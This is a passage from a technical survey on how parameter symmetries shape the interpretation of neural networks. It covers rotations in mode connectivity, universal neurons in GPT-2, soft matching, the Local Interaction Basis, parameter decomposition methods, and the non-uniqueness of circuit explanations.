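$$\langle W_1^{A},\, P\, W_1^{B} O^\top \rangle + \langle W_2^{A},\, O\, W_2^{B} P^\top \rangle$$

where the brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results.

3. **The heads.** They compare each head's query–key and value–output products, which don't depend on the coordinates inside the head, and pair the heads with the smallest differences.

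Finding the best solution for all parts at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm updates one part at a time while holding its neighbours fixed. A second method, learned matching, starts from this result and adjusts $O$ and the reorderings to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two models.

### Rotations lower the barrier

Theus and colleagues tested these methods on small vision transformers and on a pair of six-layer GPT-2-style models trained on books. The table gives the loss barriers.

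| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation of the stream | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation of the stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in which changes to the stream the method allows. In the language models, allowing rotations lowered the barrier from 1.58 to 0.41. We would expect this drop if the two models use similar directions in the stream but place them differently relative to the axes. The remaining barrier still means about 50% higher perplexity at the worst point on the path.

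However, learned matching tunes the rotation on the training loss, and a rotation of a 512-coordinate stream has 130,816 free parameters. Some of the improvement could therefore come from finding a good midpoint rather than from finding matching directions. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching barely changed the reorderings and mostly made small corrections to the rotation, so the weights alone had already given roughly the right alignment.

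They also report that the rotation from weight matching looks largely arbitrary, because its angles are spread almost evenly around the circle. But a random reordering of the coordinates would have a similar spread. The barrier that remains when the method can only reorder the stream's coordinates is better evidence that the axes differ between runs. That barrier is also consistent with the very small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the stream's original axes over random ones.

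Tran and colleagues tested whether separately trained attention heads use the same internal coordinates. They reset the first attention layer of a trained model and retrained only that layer from different seeds. Reordering the heads left 41–96% of the original barrier in loss or accuracy between runs. Rotations inside each head reduced this to 10–16%, and further adjustment within the exact symmetries reduced it to 7–12%. So two runs can learn much the same head in different internal coordinates. The test can't show whether the runs would agree on the axes of the residual stream, because the frozen layers around the retrained one already fix those axes.

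When Tran and colleagues retrained every layer, connectivity appeared only on small datasets. It did not appear on ImageNet or on three larger text datasets, even after they tried many head orders and seeds. This doesn't prove that the models learned different things, because the alignment method didn't include a rotation of the whole stream, and Tran and colleagues point out that nobody can yet certify that an alignment is the best available.

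### What a low barrier leaves open

A low barrier shows that matched parts are similar enough to average, but they may still differ a lot. In one of Singh's experiments with Adam, averaging two copies of a text model did no harm even though their heads attended to tokens differently. The loss is also a single number for the whole model, so a few hundred mismatched neurons that matter only for rare inputs may barely change it.

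Researchers can also remove symmetries before training instead of correcting for them afterwards. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes networks built this way, for example by fixing some weights at random values so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. Separately trained networks could then have linear mode connectivity without alignment. This supports Entezari's conjecture that much of the usual barrier comes from the order of the neurons. But the fixed weights are the same in every run, so they may also push the runs towards the same solution.

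### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Comparing activations gives a more direct answer for individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 models trained on the same data from different random seeds. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. As a control, they repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons, which is approximately a random rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with a neuron in each other model, averaged across those models, minus the same average in the control.

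A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

These percentages understate the share of neurons that match better than the control. A neuron whose best match scores 0.8 would miss the threshold if the best random mixture scored 0.4, even though it clearly matches better on the original axes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold. Still, the low percentages show that close one-to-one matches are rare, even between models that differ only in their seeds. A nonlinearity gives each neuron a definite axis within its own network, but another network need not place the same concept on an axis.

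The neurons that match usually have clear interpretations. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and others track position in the text. One is active in medical writing, and another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Matching neurons also tend to lie at similar depths in the different models.

Universal neurons have larger weights than other neurons and are active less often. Their values before the nonlinearity have heavy tails, as we would expect of neurons that detect one rare thing. The other neurons' values look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3. Mixing many features would also produce this pattern, so superposition may explain why most neurons have no close match in another network. Two networks could represent the same features but combine them differently in their neurons.

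*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the loss, so the models use them. Part of this effect may be due to their large weights, which tend to make a neuron matter more whether or not it recurs across models.

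### Rotating image networks gradually

Matching each neuron to its best partner can make two networks look more alike than they are, because several neurons may choose the same partner. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) describe two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a six-neuron network that contains all six of their neurons. Best-partner matching gives each small network a perfect score against the large one, while the paper's own score, soft matching, gives 50%. Soft matching weights all neurons within a network equally and, when the networks differ in size, can split a neuron's match among several partners. For networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

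They used this score to compare image classifiers while gradually rotating the activations of one network from its own axes to random ones. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It should have stayed about the same if the axes were arbitrary. The drop occurred for two ResNet20 networks with different seeds, for a ResNet20 and a VGG16 (an older design), and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

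The result shows that the networks' axes agree more than expected by chance, though Khosla and Williams stress that the axes are similar, not identical. An average score can't show whether most neurons match moderately or a few match very well. The GPT-2 results suggest there could be a small group of close matches among many weaker ones.

The same score can compare networks with brains. Khosla and Williams used scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 images. A standard method, which predicts brain responses from any linear combination of a network's units, hardly distinguished between networks or between brain regions. Soft matching, by contrast, gave convolutional networks better scores than transformers as models of the ventral stream, the brain's object-recognition pathway, and matched all the networks better to that pathway than to two others. But each measurement in such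 a scan averages over a very large number of neurons, so the study didn't compare networks with individual biological neurons.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the approach to several types of brain data. They found that the axes were consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes have advantages such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas.

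Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to test whether the axes help a network perform its task (*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*). They rewarded some networks for matching one layer of a reference network and others for avoiding a match. The matching networks were more accurate for every layer tested, and the gap was larger for deeper layers.

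This test doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. A network's soft matching score can fall because its axes are rotated or because it fails to represent what the reference represents, which would harm accuracy for reasons unrelated to the axes. Matching a trained reference also gives a network useful information about the task. A stronger test would include networks trained to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which holds the same information on different axes.

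### When matching neurons are unavoidable

*Contravariance Theory* gives a mathematical reason why neurons might have to match. It considers two networks whose values before the nonlinearity are related by a linear map plus a constant, in two successive layers. For ReLU, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first network's next layer bends wherever one of its neurons crosses zero, as long as that neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight and the data fall on both sides of the crossing.
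2. A linear map can't remove these bends, so the second network's next layer must bend at the same inputs.
3. The second network can bend only where one of its own neurons crosses zero.
4. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other. Each neuron that the first network uses must therefore have a counterpart in the second, up to scale.

The paper defines a task's difficulty for a layer as the smallest number of such neurons that a network of that design needs to solve it. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task needs at least 60, at least 60% of the neurons must match. A second theorem shows that when two networks have only the minimum number of neurons and their last layers are linearly related, their earlier layers also match.

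The theorem explains how a rotation-proof match can arise without anyone choosing the axes. But it assumes the two networks are linearly related in both layers. Versions for approximate relations give weaker guarantees. The small share of universal neurons suggests GPT-2 models are far from the ideal case, even allowing for the strict threshold.

Agreement between separately trained networks is much less certain when they have spare neurons. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied a broad family of symmetries in networks with one hidden layer, including the addition of neurons whose effects cancel out. They prove that all of these symmetries change the hidden activations by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, or by reversing those operations.

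Even one added neuron can change how similar two inputs appear. In the toy network, the hidden states on (3, 2) and (2, 3) are (1, 5) and (0, 5), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If we add a neuron that computes $10\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and give it an outgoing weight of zero, the network's output stays the same on every input, but the states become (1, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.44.

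Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks from random starts on XOR, a task in which the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks reached six different solutions, in two families that compute different functions but give the same answers on the task. The patterns of similarity between inputs were nearly uncorrelated across the families. By adding neurons, the researchers could also build networks that computed exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated similarity patterns, or different functions with highly correlated ones.

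Some structure survives all these changes. In a ReLU network, if the neurons that bend along a given line don't cancel out, every equivalent network has at least one neuron that bends there. Extra neurons can hide this shared structure in a similarity score, but can't remove it. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights makes the similarity pattern unique. In that network, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output, and the idle neuron in the example disappears because its incoming weights do nothing.

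Weight decay penalises large weights, so it could make separate runs agree where computing the same function would not. Training can also reduce agreement. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that SGD can make a network's hidden representations drift in a way that also changes how similar the representations of different inputs are to each other.

### Agreement and meaning

If neurons recur across runs, anything the runs have in common could be the cause. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the seed, which they considered the most favourable case for finding matches, so the shared architecture, optimizer and training text could all have contributed. Khosla and Williams provide better evidence that the agreement doesn't depend on one particular architecture or dataset, because they varied both. But all their classifiers were trained to recognise objects in small photographs and applied a nonlinearity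 to each unit separately. The agreement may therefore be specific to networks of this kind trained on natural images.

That would still be enough to reject the idea that the networks' neuron axes are arbitrary, but it wouldn't show that a recurring neuron stands for a concept. Massive activations recur across many language models, yet in Llama-2-7B they work like a constant bias. A unit can also have a clear meaning without recurring, as some autoencoder latents do. To establish what a recurring neuron means, researchers have to test which inputs activate it and what changes when they intervene on it.

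## Can a network be taken apart without first choosing coordinates?

Matching neurons between networks assumes that neurons are the right units to match. To avoid this assumption, researchers have studied products of weights that symmetries leave unchanged, calculated a basis from the network's behaviour, and split the weights into parts that need not align with any axis.

### Products that symmetries leave alone

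The symmetries inside an attention head don't change two products of its weight matrices: $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines the attention scores, and $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream for each token it attends to. Researchers can therefore study these products without choosing axes inside the head. With RoPE, there is a separate query–key product, $W_Q^\top R_{n-m} W_K$, for each distance between tokens.

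The products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. If $Q$ rotates the stream, $W_O W_V$ becomes $Q\,W_O W_V\,Q^\top$, so the product is covariant, but its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its main directions, are invariant.

A product describes a head as a whole but doesn't divide it into parts. Suppose that a head's value–output product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

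We could describe this head as one part that doubles the first coordinate and another that doubles the second. We could also describe it as one part that doubles the component along (0.6, 0.8) and another that doubles the component along (−0.8, 0.6). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If the singular values differed, the singular value decomposition would pick out one pair, but only because it requires perpendicular directions, and a model's concepts may not be perpendicular.

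### Removing the redundancy from the architecture

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose building transformers from invariant quantities in the first place. In their idealized attention layer, the score for tokens $i$ and $j$ depends only on dot products between the token vectors, and the output is a weighted average of those vectors:

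$$s_{ij} = f\big(x_i \cdot x_j,\; x_i \cdot x_i,\; x_j \cdot x_j\big), \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $f$ is a small learned function and $a_{ij}$ are the attention proportions. If we rotate every token vector, the scores stay the same and the outputs rotate too, without any change to the weights.

The layer achieves this by having no query, key, value or output matrices. François and Ravera note that unrestricted learned matrices would generally break the symmetry. Leaving them out is a severe restriction, because two token vectors of equal length then always give $s_{ij} = s_{ji}$, whereas an ordinary head can give a high score to a verb's query with a noun's key and a low score to the noun's query with the verb's key.

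They also suggest keeping ordinary vectors but expressing them in terms of the main directions of the current text's token vectors. The resulting coordinates don't depend on how the stream was rotated, apart from ties and arbitrary signs. But the main directions differ between texts, so the first coordinate could represent different concepts in different texts.

A third proposal is for the optimizer to update the product of the value and output matrices, instead of each matrix separately, and then reduce the product to the rank that the head allows. For a head in Llama-2-70B, this means storing 67.1 million numbers instead of 2.1 million. Splitting the product into two factors saves the memory but brings the redundancy back. Another option is to remove the part of each update that only moves the weights along their orbit. This requires a measure of distance between weight settings, and according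 to the paper there is no canonical one.

These are mathematical proposals without experiments. They differ from the networks with some weights fixed at random, where the fixed weights break the symmetries.

### Redundancy that depends on the data

Another approach still uses a basis but chooses it by a rule that gives equivalent networks the same one. Kim's balancing of paired matrices is a simple rule of this kind for choosing scales.

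Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that trained networks contain more redundancy than their architecture implies. They identify three sources:

- **Dependent activations.** If two coordinates are equal on every training input, only the sum of the weights that read them matters. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) then all do the same thing.
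- **Dependent gradients.** If the later layers ignore a direction, the weights that write to it can take any value.
- **Synchronized ReLUs.** If two neurons are active on exactly the same inputs, they behave linearly there, and the next layer can undo a small mixing of the two.

These are not strictly symmetries, because the two equal coordinates could differ on a new input. A method that removes them describes what the network does on a particular dataset.

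To measure how much redundancy remains, they define an effective parameter count. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose outputs on the data differ from the original's by less than $\varepsilon$ (in average squared error), the count is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon) = 2\,\varepsilon\, \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} \log V(\varepsilon)$$

For two weights that matter only through their product, the settings with nearly the same output form a strip around a curve. The strip's width grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which gives an effective parameter count of 1 instead of 2. How to choose $\varepsilon$ for a real network is still an open problem.

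### The Interaction Basis and its local version

The Interaction Basis removes the first two kinds of redundancy. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a cheaper version that works as follows:

1. Record each chosen layer's activations over a dataset, subtract the average, and find the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.
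2. Drop the directions with almost no variance and rescale the others to a variance of 1.
3. Starting near the output and working backwards, calculate how each feature in the next layer responds to each direction in this one, for every input. Collect these gradients in one large matrix.
4. Rotate the axes to the matrix's right singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by their effect on the next layer. Drop those with no effect and multiply each of the others by its singular value.

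No layer follows the last one, so the method only centres it and rotates it to its principal components. In step 3, the original Interaction Basis uses the effect on the final layer instead of the next layer, and it gave similar results.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the next layer computes 3 times the second. Principal component analysis would rank the first coordinate higher because it varies more. The Local Interaction Basis drops the first coordinate because it has no effect on the next layer, and gives the second a strength of 3. If we double the second coordinate and halve its weight in the next layer, step 2 cancels the doubling and the strength is still 3.

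The same holds for any invertible change of coordinates. Step 2 whitens the activations, which leaves only a rotation between two equivalent copies, and step 4 removes that rotation. The resulting basis is the same for both copies, apart from signs, ties and the cut-off for "almost no variance".

The researchers first compared this basis with principal components in five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Such models solve this task by representing numbers as waves, so a good direction should follow a single frequency. Across the five models, 74 of the leading directions in the new basis did so, compared with 68 principal components, but the entire difference came from one model. The new basis was better at leaving out directions that the models don't use. In the middle layer, it included about 3 of these across the five models, while principal components included about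 14.

The method did better on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. In every layer of all five networks, it preserved accuracy with fewer connections than principal components required, and about 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. It also found a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. Setting that direction to the average value for the image's true group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which confirms that the network uses the direction to tell the two groups apart.

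In GPT-2 small, the first four directions mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and the rest were no easier to interpret than principal components. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1. They concluded that the method in its current form doesn't work for large language models.

A rule can therefore give the same axes for every equivalent network without those axes being meaningful. The method may have failed partly because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a model stores five features in two dimensions, as in the pentagon, no choice of two axes can give each feature its own. But the experiment doesn't show that this caused the failure.

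### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition allows more parts than dimensions, and it divides the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each as large as the whole network, and trains them with three losses:

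- **Faithfulness:** the components should add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** for each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much every component matters and keeps the top $k$. These alone should reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** the matrices in the active components should have low rank. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so the loss adds up $\lambda^p$ over their singular values $\lambda$, with $p$ between 0 and 1.

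On a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the method found one component for each feature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true weights. A singular value decomposition could have found at most two components. On another model, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function. It could also find components that spanned two layers, but with more errors.

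The method needs a great deal of memory, and the researchers have to guess $k$ in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid both problems. They split each matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the activations along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. For each input $x$, small trained networks predict every subcomponent's causal importance $g_c(x)$, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and training penalizes changes in the output. A second penalty, on $|g_c(x)|^p$, pushes the importances towards zero.

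It should therefore make no difference whether a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is fully on, partly on or off. Suppose a network has a single weight of 6, and we split it into 6 + 6 − 6. We could claim that the network uses the first part for cats, the second for dogs and the third for nothing. The parts add up to the original weight, and the first part alone gives the right output on cats. But if we leave the dog part on as well, the weight becomes 12 and the output is wrong, so the split describes two mechanisms that the network doesn't have.

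The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models, and in two harder ones that the attribution-based method couldn't handle reliably.

The adversarial Parameter Decomposition method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter test by also searching for the most damaging combination of masks. Errors from many unimportant subcomponents can partly cancel under random masks, but the adversarial search finds masks under which they add up. The method also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, and puts any weights the subcomponents don't account for into a separate remainder, which it is designed to keep small.

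### Results on a language model

The researchers, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were used. On average, about 2% of those used (205) mattered at each token position.

The table gives the model's loss when only different sets of subcomponents are switched on. The last column shows how much of the original training would have produced a model with the same loss.

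| Subcomponents | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks, limited by importance | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents marked as important therefore preserve much of the model's behaviour but lose what it learned in most of its training. In the adversarial test, which is harder to pass, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can completely change the output.

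The method used about the same number of subcomponents when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, which is better than sparse autoencoders usually do. Transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to approximate a layer's computation, split their features more finely as they grew. The method also reproduced the model better than transcoders at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

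The subcomponents also divide up the query–key product, which the first approach left whole:

$$W_Q^\top R_{n-m} W_K = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_c\, \big(u_c^\top R_{n-m}\, u_{c'}\big)\, v_{c'}^\top$$

Here $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. Each term has one direction to detect in the attending token, another to detect in the token it attends to, and a number for how strongly the pair raises the score at that distance. In the second layer, one query subcomponent was important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Removing their term from the scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them substantially. A single mechanism can therefore extend over several heads.

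The adversarial test also matters for explanations of single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raised this to 0.895, but adversarial masks on the remaining subcomponents reduced it to below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that the six are sufficient to produce the word but are only a small part of the computation, and that much earlier work on circuits probably has the same problem.

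### Which symmetries the objectives respect

Suppose a symmetry replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $AWB^{-1}$. A subcomponent $uv^\top$ becomes $(Au)(B^{-\top}v)^\top$, which still has rank one. Masking the subcomponents and then applying the symmetry gives the same network as applying the symmetry first, so the symmetry leaves the output unchanged for every choice of masks. The parts of the objective that compare outputs are therefore unchanged by rotations, rescalings and general invertible matrices.

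The parts that measure the size of weights are invariant only under rotations, reflections and reorderings. For example, suppose a component has one singular value of 4 in the value matrix and one of 4 in the output matrix. With $p = \tfrac12$, the simplicity loss is 2 + 2 = 4. If we multiply the value matrix by 4 and divide the output matrix by 4, the singular values become 16 and 1, and the loss rises to 4 + 1 = 5, even though the rank it stands in for is unchanged.

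| Method | If a symmetry rotates a space | If it stretches a space | What replaces the choice of axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head products | Same map | Same map | Treating the whole head as one unit |
| Local Interaction Basis | Same basis | Same basis, apart from cut-offs | Perpendicular directions, ranked by effect |
| Attribution-based decomposition | Equivalent components | Components can change | Few components of low rank |
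| Stochastic decomposition | Equivalent components | Components can change unless they sum exactly to the weights | Few important rank-one parts |
| Adversarial decomposition | Equivalent components | Components can change because of the remainder | The same, with each part important on few inputs |

For the decompositions, the table describes the best solution, and an actual training run may find a different one.

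Some of the evidence from the language model also depends on how the weights are scaled. The researchers first inferred that subcomponents span several heads from the size of their weights in each head. Multiplying one head's queries by a number and dividing its keys by the same number changes those sizes but not the attention scores, so their experiments on attention scores don't have this weakness.

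All of these objectives depend on how a network is divided into layers. Braun and colleagues point out that their method may assign a higher rank to a network that spreads a computation over two layers than to one that performs the same computation in a single layer. They would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on the division into layers, but don't have one.

### Is simplicity a better choice than axes?

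The main objection is that each method replaces the choice of axes with a choice of simplicity measure, such as rank or sparsity, and a different measure could divide the network into different parts.

Suppose that cars and trucks each appear in 10% of texts, and that a layer writes the same "vehicle" direction $u$ for both. The matrix contains

$$u\, v_{\text{car}}^\top + u\, v_{\text{truck}}^\top = u\, (v_{\text{car}} + v_{\text{truck}})^\top$$

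We can count this as two rank-one subcomponents, each important in 10% of texts, or as one that is important in 20%. The average importance, summed over subcomponents, is 0.2 either way. The adversarial method favours two because its penalty grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency, whereas a penalty that grew more slowly than frequency would favour one.

The methods' developers defend their choice with the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest complete description. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that a short description of the weights in use isn't the same as a short description of the computation, and that there is no principled, general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity yet.

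Success on toy models only partly answers the question. Braun and colleagues identified the true mechanisms of the five-feature model partly by arguing that they are faithful, minimal and simple, the same properties their method optimizes. The test therefore shows that the optimization works, but not that these are the right properties to optimize.

Choosing a measure of simplicity differs from choosing coordinates because it leads to claims that can be tested. If a decomposition marks a subcomponent as unimportant, anyone can remove it and check whether the output changes. The split of 6 into 6 + 6 − 6 fails this test, and so do many of the small circuits that seem to explain a prediction. No such test can show that a choice of axes in the residual stream is wrong, because every rotated copy of the model gives the same outputs.

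This reply justifies rejecting some decompositions, but more than one can remain. In the vehicle example, removing the truck part changes how the network handles texts about trucks but not texts about cars, whether we count that part as its own mechanism or as half of a larger one.

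## Must a feature be fixed by the function to be real?

A language model's outputs nearly determine its final hidden states. If two models of the same width give every token the same score on every input, one invertible matrix converts the first model's final states into the second's. There is no such guarantee for earlier layers, where researchers look for most features. Researchers disagree about whether a feature has to follow from the function.

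### What equal outputs fix

Lee and Kondor (2026) prove the result for the last layer in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the final states of two models on input $x$, each with $d$ coordinates, and let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the matrices that turn these states into scores. The proof assumes that model A's states span all $d$ dimensions and that both matrices have rank $d$. Equal outputs mean $U_B h_B(x) = U_A h_A(x)$ for every $x$.

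1. Since $U_B$ has rank $d$, some matrix $L$ undoes it, so that $L U_B = I$. Multiplying both sides by $L$ gives $h_B(x) = L U_A h_A(x)$. The matrix $M = L U_A$ therefore converts every state of model A into the matching state of model B.
2. Putting this back into the first equation gives $U_B M h_A(x) = U_A h_A(x)$ for every $x$. The states span the space, so $U_B M = U_A$.
3. $U_A$ has rank $d$, so $M$ must have rank $d$ too, which makes it invertible. No other matrix would work, again because the states span the space.

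For example, take two models with two coordinates and three tokens:

$$U_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When model A's state is (2, 3), model B's is (2, 5), and both give the scores 2, 3 and 5. The probe (0, 1) reads the value 3 from model A, and the probe (−1, 1) reads the same value from model B. Linear probes are stable in the sense that whatever one can read from either model, another can read from the other. Probes limited to a single coordinate lack this property, since one can read the 3 from model A but neither coordinate of model B contains it.

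Softmax and output biases weaken the result slightly, because the final states may then also differ by a constant vector. RMSNorm strengthens it, because once the gains are folded into the readout matrix, all final states have the same length in both models. If the states are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection can preserve all their lengths.

Lee and Kondor also tested how changing coordinates affects a probe that depends on the axes. They fitted quadratic probes, which can multiply pairs of coordinates, to artificial data in 64 dimensions and then applied 20 random changes of coordinates. The full quadratic probe, rewritten for the new coordinates, gave the same scores to about ten decimal places. A probe confined to its original 50 terms fell to an $R^2$ of −18.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

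Real models never have exactly equal outputs, but an approximate version of the theorem covers models whose outputs are close. Some probes transfer even between model families. Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and used unlabelled texts to align the directions those probes can detect with directions in Mistral-7B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transferred probes scored 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but only 0.67 for jailbreak attempts. When they moved the probes to a model with random weights, scores were near chance for four of five concepts.

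### Same outputs, unrelated hidden states

The proof relies on the map from the final state to the scores being linear. A state in an earlier layer passes through nonlinear layers that can turn two different states into the same output, so the output no longer determines the state. Lee and Kondor expect middle layers to obey weaker or only approximate symmetries.

These two networks both compute XOR for binary inputs $a$ and $b$:

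$$\text{A: } \text{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1) \qquad\quad \text{B: } \text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$$

| Inputs | Hidden state of A | Hidden state of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network A counts the inputs that are on and makes a correction if both are. Network B has a separate detector for each input being on alone. Network A has the same hidden state for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but different states for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and network B does the reverse. No function, linear or not, can therefore convert either network's states into the other's. The theorem doesn't apply, even though the readout is linear, because a single output gives a readout matrix of rank 1, which is too low to fix two coordinates.

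The difference starts to matter outside the four permitted inputs. On (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. A language model receives only whole tokens, but researchers who steer it or patch its activations put it into states that text may never produce. Its behavior in those states depends on its implementation, which we can't determine from its ordinary outputs.

### One network, thousands of explanations

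Even when the weights are fixed, there may be no single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could enumerate candidate explanations, which they did in two ways.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly after everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such labelings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

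They also worked in the other direction, starting from formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas but found 159 ways to assign the steps to neurons that passed every test, including some for each formula.

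When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the formula-first search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

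The circuit counts partly reflect a lenient test, which a circuit passes if it works in isolation, even if the complete network gets its answer another way. Méloux and colleagues suggest also testing the parts that an explanation leaves out, and the adversarial masks used in parameter decomposition do something similar. This objection applies less to the 159 placements, because those tests intervened on the whole network. It is unclear how much of the problem carries over to language models, which have to perform many tasks with the same weights.

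### Maps that can find any algorithm

Researchers who start from an algorithm usually allow themselves to rotate a layer's activations before matching coordinates to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if they may use any reversible map instead, including nonlinear ones. They prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, under these conditions:

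- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every input leaves its own distinct state at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

When different inputs produce distinct states, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state and supply whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. If a researcher changes that value, the map can convert the new value into a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

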